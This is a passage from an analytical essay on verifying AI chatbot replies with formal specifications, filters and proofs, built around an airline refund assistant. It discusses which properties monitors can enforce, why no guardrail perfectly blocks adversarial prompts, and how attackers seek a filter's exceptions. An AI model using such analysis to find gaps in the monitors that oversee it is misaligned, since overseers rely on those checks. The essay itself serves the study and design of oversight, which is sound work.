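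Six agents then attempted each of the 285 tasks five times. None came close to full compliance. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, passed 56.8% of its attempts on a telecom company's manual and 35.4% on a retailer's. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 58% involved a required call the agent never made, 20% a forbidden call, and only 2% calls in the wrong order. Agents often changed an order without first looking up whether the manual allowed the change. These were mostly small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

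### The case for explicit rules

People who favor explicit rules argue that these are rules others can inspect and challenge. In *Alignment Studio*, an early example, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues at IBM (2024) wanted a chatbot for employees to follow the company's 46-page conduct guidelines, which contain 306 policies. They object to leaving such rules to a model's developer, whose general idea of harm may not suit a particular company. A bank may not want its chatbot to mention competitors, while a medical service needs to name body parts that a general filter might treat as profanity.

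The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that if trade-offs hidden inside a model govern what people can do with it, that power is "prima facie illegitimate and unjustified". If the policies are written down, an employee can at least find the one behind a refusal and object to it.

Alignment Studio uses the policies to generate about 76,000 training examples, trains a model on them and has people try to make the model misbehave. None of these steps proves anything about a reply. The policies also depend on knowledge that the guidelines don't contain. A machine can't apply "An employee may not work for a competitor" without a list of competitors, so the researchers add a structured database of companies and their relationships.

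Caputo defends rules on different grounds, arguing that a principle such as "be good for humanity" leaves the model to decide what the words mean. Legal positivism treats law as rules made by a recognized authority, and in Hart's version, decisions in particular cases fill in what the rules mean. Caputo therefore suggests showing people concrete applications of a principle and asking which ones match their understanding of it. People who disagree about principles may still agree about many cases. Caputo hasn't tested the proposal and acknowledges that a language model might generate mostly typical cases and miss the disputed ones.

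### The formalism trap

Critics reply that some concepts lose their meaning when turned into formulas. In a 2019 paper on fairness in machine learning, Andrew Selbst and colleagues named this the "formalism trap". They argued that fairness depends on context and procedure and is open to dispute, so no mathematical definition can capture all of it.

For example, suppose a passenger who uses a wheelchair misses a flight because the airline's staff never came to help them board. The flight left on time, so in the airline's refund rule "cancelled" is false and "delay" is 0, and the solver correctly proves that no refund is due. But whoever chose the variables was thinking only of late and cancelled flights, and probably didn't notice that this excluded the passenger's complaint. The proof makes the exclusion look like a matter of logic, although it came from that person's choice of variables.

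Defenders of explicit rules can answer that someone makes such choices in any system. A model trained on past decisions might treat the passenger just as badly, and nobody could point to the reason. With a formula, an advocate for disabled passengers can see that a variable is missing and ask the airline to add it.

This is a good answer if people outside the company can read the rules, but they often can't. A company may keep its policy model private, and few passengers can read formal logic. Publishing test cases with their verdicts would help more. Reviewers of Amazon's policy models already write questions with expected answers, and passengers could understand and dispute those much more easily than formulas.

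Whether to write a norm as an explicit rule depends on the norm. An explicit rule for refund deadlines loses little and tells passengers what they can rely on. A formula for "treat passengers with respect" would cover only a few kinds of disrespect, and staff might come to treat avoiding those as their whole duty. A pipeline can still block obvious cases, such as insults, as long as passengers can complain to a person about the rest.

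### Passing a check and complying with the law

A draft can pass every check and still break the law, because the formal check compares it with the airline's policy, which might itself be unlawful. If a statute gave passengers a year to request a refund, the airline's 90-day limit would be invalid, and refusals based on it would be illegal despite a correct proof that they follow the policy.

Companies are also responsible for what their chatbots write. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim about an answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website correctly stated that the reduction was not available after travel,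 and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the website more than another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to many companies.

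A formal check would probably have caught this mistake, because the reply contradicted a clear written policy. The airline could also use its records of such checks as evidence that it took care, but a court could still ask who vetted the formulas, how often the system passed wrong answers and what the company did about complaints.

A filter can create liability. A passenger who believed the fictional airline's outdated 60-day notice and gave up a valid claim would have an argument much like Moffatt's, and the airline could hardly blame the language model for a sentence its own staff wrote.

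### What a filter can do for duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act contains duties of several kinds. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the act and its transparency rules on August 2, 2026. An amendment that postponed some of its deadlines had entered into force on July 27, but as the law firm Cobalt explains, the transparency duties in Article 50 still applied from August 2. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. The table shows where five duties stood in December 2026 and how much a filter can contribute:

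| Duty | Status in December 2026 | What a filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act) | Applies since August 2, 2026 | Meet the duty in most text chats |
| Mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it (AI Act) | Applies, including to older systems since December 2, 2026 | Support it |
| Use only the personal data that a purpose requires (GDPR) | Applies | Support it |
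| Manage risks and provide human oversight in high-risk uses, such as credit scoring (AI Act) | Postponed to December 2, 2027 | Very little, because the duty concerns the organization |
| Respect people's right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions (GDPR) | Applies | Very little, because the duty concerns the organization |

The duty to disclose does not apply when it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. "Obvious" is a standard, but the airline can avoid interpreting it by always adding the notice. Operators can often replace a standard with a stricter rule in this way when following the rule adds little burden.

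Marking is harder to check. A final stage can attach a mark to each message and confirm that it is there, but the act also requires marking methods to be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Robustness depends on what happens when people copy or edit the text, which a filter can't detect. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that systems already on the market before August 2 got extra time to meet the marking duty but not the disclosure duty.

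The airline's filter can remove personal data, such as a card number, from a reply, but it can't determine whether the airline needed to store the number, how long the airline keeps it or which staff can read it. Companies may also need different rules if the law changes. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission's November 2025 package of digital reforms also covers the GDPR, so an operator should check the regulation's current wording before encoding any of it.

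Some prohibitions are also hard to enforce with a filter. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation among the practices banned since February 2025. A filter that can check the number of seats can block a false claim like "only one seat left at this price", but it can't recognize every manipulative message, because whether a message manipulates someone depends on the reader and the situation.

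The GDPR's right concerning automated decisions applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it has exceptions. Refusing an ordinary airline refund may not be significant enough. If it is, better wording won't help, because the duty concerns how the airline makes the decision. The airline may need an employee who reviews the case and has the authority to change the result. A clerk who approves whatever the solver returns probably wouldn't be enough.

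## What can such a pipeline guarantee, and what can it not?

A gray-box pipeline can guarantee that no text it releases breaks the specification, but only if the specification matches what its writers meant, the translation into formulas is faithful, the labels are right, and nothing changes the text after the check. The solver's proof establishes none of these conditions, because it starts from formulas and labels that a person or another part of the pipeline has supplied.

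### The conditions one by one

The airline can prove one of the conditions and measure two others. For the last it has to rely on someone's judgment.

| Condition | How the airline can establish it | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes the text after the check | Proof | The filter adds the outdated 60-day notice |
| The labels are right | Measurement | The labeler takes "I never boarded" to mean that the passenger travelled |
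| The translation is faithful | Measurement | The translator turns "a refund is not out of the question" into "refund due" |
| The specification matches what its authors meant | Judgment | No variable covers a passenger whom the staff failed to help on board |

The condition about edits is the easiest to meet. Just before release, a short program can compare the outgoing text with the text that passed, character by character, and hold the message if they differ. Engineers can prove this program correct. The guarantee also needs a solver without bugs, but many solvers can output a proof that a second, much smaller program can check.

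Staff can check the labels and the translation by working through a sample of drafts by hand and counting the disagreements. TRAC's theorem assumes that the labeler makes no mistakes, while ARc's 99.4% is a measurement of the whole system. If staff review 3,000 released answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. Confirming the one-in-a-billion rate that Emde and colleagues calculated for a busy service would take about 3 billion reviews. The result also holds only for questions like those in the sample, which excludes the unusual questions someone might send to trick the assistant.

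People have to judge whether a specification matches what its writers intended, and experts often judge wrongly. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems that each come with a reference specification in the formal language Lean. They found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one. The count is debatable because a vague problem can have more than one defensible reading. Still, a refund policy should be harder to specify than a programming exercise.

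### Missing rules and wrong rules

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, which describes a pipeline for railway data, lists two ways a specification can let an error through. A rule may never have been formalized, or it may have been formalized wrongly, in which case bad data can pass and the solver will report success.

The first risk is large even in an industry with long experience of formal methods. Engineers at CLEARSY collected 147 rules from four of the documents that define the European Train Control System. Only 43 of these concern things that the project's track data describes, such as the distance between two transponders. Checking the other 104 would require something more, such as a simulation of the train's onboard computer or knowledge of operating procedures. The team had formalized 22 of the 43, along with 60 house rules that aren't in the documents. When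 the solver passes a dataset, it has therefore checked about one in seven of the official rules. An airline could calculate the same fraction for its refund policy and the laws that apply to it, to show how much a verdict of "valid" covers.

The solver also separates rules that the data satisfies from rules that never applied. On a dataset with planted errors, 42 rules produced 28 passes, 7 failures and 7 results of "none". All the failures matched planted errors. "None" means that the data contained nothing the rule applied to, as when a rule limits the length of a loop and the track has no loops. A cruder checker would count those seven as passes. The airline needs the same distinction, because drafts about late flights don't test a rule about denied boarding.

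The second risk is harder to quantify. Claude wrote the rules, and an engineer has to compare each one with the railway document behind it. Some drafts contained plausible mistakes, such as confusing a position along one stretch of track with a position on the whole network. The software or a reviewer caught the mistakes that the paper describes, but the review was still under way, so it isn't known how many wrong rules reviewers miss. The solver is certified for use with the most safety-critical class of railway software, but the programs that convert its data are not, so translation is the less secure step here too.

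The paper also lists two risks that come from the language model. The model's abilities may change between versions, and an engineer's input may contain text that the model treats as instructions. Neither can get a bad edit past a correct rule, but both can increase the number of bad edits the rules have to catch.

### What blocking and editing can enforce

A filter may be unable to enforce even a correct specification. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that monitors that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that something bad never happens, where no later event can undo a violation. "Never show a card number" is a safety property, but "Every passenger who asks for a refund eventually gets a decision" is not, because a conversation without a decision may still reach one, and stopping the conversation would prevent the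 decision.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) explains that these monitors enforce a larger class of policies. For example, the airline might require that a promise of a refund and the order to pay it always go together. Whichever comes first, the record breaks the rule until the other follows. A monitor that can only stop the program has to prevent the first step, so no refund ever goes through. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions holds back the promise until the payment order arrives, then releases both.

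The actions of a rule-based filter match these two kinds of monitor fairly closely:

| What the filter does | Power it needs | A rule it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a message | Stopping | No message contains a card number |
| Redacts part of a message | Suppressing | No message contains a card number, and the rest still goes out |
| Appends a notice | Inserting | Every message about a refund ends with the notice |
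| Holds a message and releases it later | Suppressing and inserting | A promise and its payment order go together |

A filter that sees a whole message before release can enforce any testable rule about that message by blocking it if it breaks the rule. The difference between the two kinds of monitor matters when the rule requires the airline to send something.

Inserting text helps only if the filter has the correct text to insert. The right refund decision has to come from the repair loop, and no theorem guarantees that the model will ever produce a draft that passes. The airline can promise every passenger a decision only if staff make the decision when the loop fails.

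### When a perfect filter can exist

A perfect filter blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. A filter could do either one alone by blocking everything or passing everything. Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that one algorithm can determine, for every text and in finite time, whether the text breaks the rule.

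One direction is immediate, since such an algorithm can itself serve as the filter. The other direction turns a perfect filter into an algorithm:

1. Take any text whose status is in question.
2. Run the model on every prompt with every possible series of random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce any text.
3. Give the text and the prompt to the filter. The filter is never wrong about the model's output, so its verdict settles whether the text breaks the rule.

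If the rule is undecidable, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of exceptions would make it perfect, but the theorem rules out a perfect filter.

A rule that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but the rule "no false statements of arithmetic" is undecidable once the statements can include both addition and multiplication. The rule "no program that would ever take a harmful action" is also undecidable, because a program might run a harmless calculation and do harm only if the calculation ends. To judge every such program, a filter would have to determine which calculations end, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general.

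The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, as Amer and colleagues acknowledge. Real systems limit the length of a reply, so the number of forbidden texts is finite and a complete list of them would be a perfect filter. That list would be too long to write out, but the theorem doesn't rule out a shorter perfect filter for a particular system.

Undecidability does not set a minimum for a filter's average error either. Some finite set of texts accounts for 99.9% of what the model writes. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of the model's outputs. But someone has to classify the set correctly, and if the rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can do that for every finite set.

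A low average error offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α · σ · λ

Here α is the chance that a given use comes from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden text past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that results when one does. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least $5,000, the expected loss is at least 50 cents per use, however well the filter works for ordinary customers.

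The airline's refund policy uses only true-or-false variables and comparisons with fixed numbers, so it is decidable, and the theorem does not limit the solver. The difficulty comes earlier, in identifying which sentences make a given claim. Amer and colleagues treat the rule as an exact set of forbidden texts, but nobody has an exact set of the English sentences that amount to "no refund is due". Open texture is an obstacle for words such as "fair" or "harmful" before the question of decidability arises.

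Their treatment of actions is more useful in practice. No algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever order a payment, but a monitor that can see and stop every action can refuse the payment order when it comes, without error. The airline can therefore enforce "no payment without an approved claim" exactly, at the payment system, whatever the assistant writes. It can't do the same for a misleading sentence, because delivering the text causes the harm, so something has to judge the text first.

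### NIST's proof

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. It appears in a paper by one of the agency's scientists, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. The main theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts proofs, and adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

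1. Take a forbidden prompt x and a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
2. The statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt.
3. Now imagine that the checker could confirm a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then go through all prompts and all proofs in order, and output the first x with a valid proof.
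4. That program is short. The only part that grows is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is shorter than n and yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement.

The checker can therefore never confirm such a statement. From this, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion doesn't follow. To block x, a guardrail only needs to recognize that x is forbidden. It doesn't need to prove the statement that the checker can't prove, which is about the length of programs. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", a simple search catches all of them, even though, for large n, no checker can prove the statement about program length for any of them. A second version of the theorem, for prompts of limited length, has the same gap. In one of the two cases in its proof, the statement that the checker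 fails to prove is false.

NIST may well be right about guardrails that judge meaning, but the evidence is empirical. Vassilev cites recent experiments in which prompt-based attacks against AI agents nearly always succeeded. NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and planning to limit the damage when one succeeds. Operators should do all of this regardless of the theorem.

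Requiring a filter to be fast also limits what it can guarantee. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there can be harmful text that no fast filter can distinguish from harmless text. Those assumptions are unproved, but no one has refuted them.

### How many wrong answers get through

Labels and translations are never perfect, so an operator needs to know how many wrong answers will reach users. That number depends on three rates: the share of drafts that are wrong (w), the share of wrong drafts that pass the check (a, the false acceptance rate) and the share of correct drafts that the check stops (r, the false rejection rate).

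share of released answers that are wrong = w·a ÷ (w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − r))

Suppose a pipeline with a 5% false acceptance rate and a 10% false rejection rate checks 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong. It releases 5 of the wrong drafts and 810 of the 900 right ones, so about 0.6% of the 815 released answers are wrong.

If half of the drafts are wrong, 25 wrong ones and 450 right ones pass, so about 5.3% of the released answers are wrong. A released answer is now nearly nine times as likely to be wrong as before, even though the check itself has not changed.

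Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by a ÷ (1 − r), which here is 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or 1/18. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 162, and odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 18. A checker that passes few wrong answers can still have a modest effect if it also passes few right ones. In An and colleagues' test, ARc passed under 2% of wrong answers but only 15% of right ones, so it cut the odds of a wrong answer by a factor of about 8.

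Retrying doesn't reduce the share of passing answers that are wrong. In the first example, the check stops 185 drafts. If the model writes 185 new ones with the same error rate, about 150 right answers and 0.9 wrong ones pass, so the wrong share is again 0.6%. After enough rounds, every passenger has an answer, and about 6 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

In practice, retrying can increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because failures come mostly from hard questions. Suppose the model always answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets the other 200 wrong half of the time. It is still wrong 10% of the time overall, and the share after the first round is still 0.6%. But with unlimited retries, all 200 hard questions eventually get an accepted answer, and 5.3% of those answers are wrong. That makes about 10.5 wrong answers in 1,000, or 1.05%. If the model always gets a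 question wrong, the chance that the check accepts at least one of ten differently worded attempts is 40%, assuming the check's errors are independent.

Feedback changes this only if it improves the new drafts. If it lowers the share of wrong drafts to 2%, about 0.1% of the answers released in that round are wrong. An operator should therefore measure how often repaired drafts are wrong, as well as how often they pass.

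A second check with the same error rates can help a great deal or not at all. These are the results for the same 1,000 drafts when a draft has to pass every check:

| Checks | Wrong answers released | Right answers released | Right answers blocked | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |
| One | 5 | 810 | 90 | 0.61% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.25 | 729 | 171 | 0.03% |
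| Two, sharing all their errors | 5 | 810 | 90 | 0.61% |
| Two, sharing only false acceptances | 5 | 729 | 171 | 0.68% |

If the two checks make independent errors, the second removes 95% of the remaining wrong answers but nearly doubles the number of right answers that the pipeline blocks. If they make all the same mistakes, the second check adds only delay. The worst case is the last row, where both checks miss the same wrong answers but stop different right ones. The airline then blocks more right answers, and the answers it releases are slightly less reliable.

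Real checks fall somewhere between these cases. Two solvers given the same formulas are affected by the same translation errors, so running both mainly guards against bugs in the solvers. A second translator from a different model family should share fewer errors with the first. The rule-based filter usually doesn't count as a second check in this sense because it checks for different problems. For example, a filter that looks for card numbers doesn't check the refund decision.

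*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports the closest experiment. The researchers put filters around a range of language models and varied how many times each filter could query the model. The simplest filter drew several replies and kept the one with the lowest risk score. Allowing more queries reduced the share of harmful replies at first, but it then leveled off above zero for every model and every kind of filter.

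This fits the arithmetic, because a filter that ranks replies can use extra samples to avoid the ones it recognizes as risky, but not harmful ones that it scores as safe. The level at which the curves flattened is less informative, because keywords determined both the simplest filter's scores and the researchers' own count of harmful replies. The result is better evidence about weak filters than about filters in general, although Dutt and colleagues take it as a sign of a lasting "harm floor".

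### Proof as a route to safe AI

Some researchers want to use proof for much more than checking refund decisions. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only way to control very capable AI. People would state the requirements, and a system could run only with a machine-checked proof that it meets them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification within that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

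Such a pipeline is attractive because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Kleppmann (2025) makes this argument for ordinary software in *Prediction*. Nobody has to trust the language model, which can write nonsense while it looks for a proof, because a small, well-tested checker will reject anything invalid and make the model try again.

Critics accept this but reply that the risk moves into the specification and the world model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the formal-methods firm Runtime Verification, makes this case. It discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but they point out that the exercise doesn't establish that the code is correct, because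 a proof covers only its own model and specification.

In October 2026 it became clear that proofs of code had become much faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

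The project's specifications took little work to write because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and report any crash. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmers wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof checker, confirmed them. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years.

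The proofs cover 239 entry points, where the tests feed in data. They assume a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a model of how Linux behaves, and a program that does one thing at a time. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, as EconoTimes notes, so a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer.

Engineers are already removing some of these restrictions. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, a processor type much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. The proof is about the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

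*Who Watches the Watchers* gives a smaller example of what a specification can leave out. It examines a file-compression library with a proof in Lean. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. An AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on the library, and the bugs it found were in parts that the proofs didn't cover. The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data the same size, and it doesn't specify what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file that the compressor never produced.

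Sometimes people can check the specification well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks, and that Lean checked it. A separate program then confirmed that the final theorem matched the version in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Without that second step, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. The comparison was possible because mathematicians had already agreed on a one-line statement of the theorem.

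These results show that Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple were right to expect machines to find proofs on a scale that people can't. For software, the effort that proofs require is no longer a good reason to dismiss the plan. But the critics' objection still stands, because the successes are in areas where people can state exactly what they want. For example, "exits normally" is easy to define, and its world model describes a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented.

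A proof that an AI's advice never harms anyone would need a definition of harm, which we don't have, and a model of what readers do with advice. Making proofs easier to produce supplies neither. Even for software, Keles (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026) is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things.

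The airline would benefit most easily from verifying the pipeline's own code. It could ask for a proof that the release program sends only text that has passed the check, that the masking program never leaves sixteen digits in a row, and that the payment system refuses any order without an approved claim. All three are exact properties of ordinary programs. People still have to judge whether the refund formula is fair to passengers, or even matches what the airline's managers intended, by reading it and trying it on cases.
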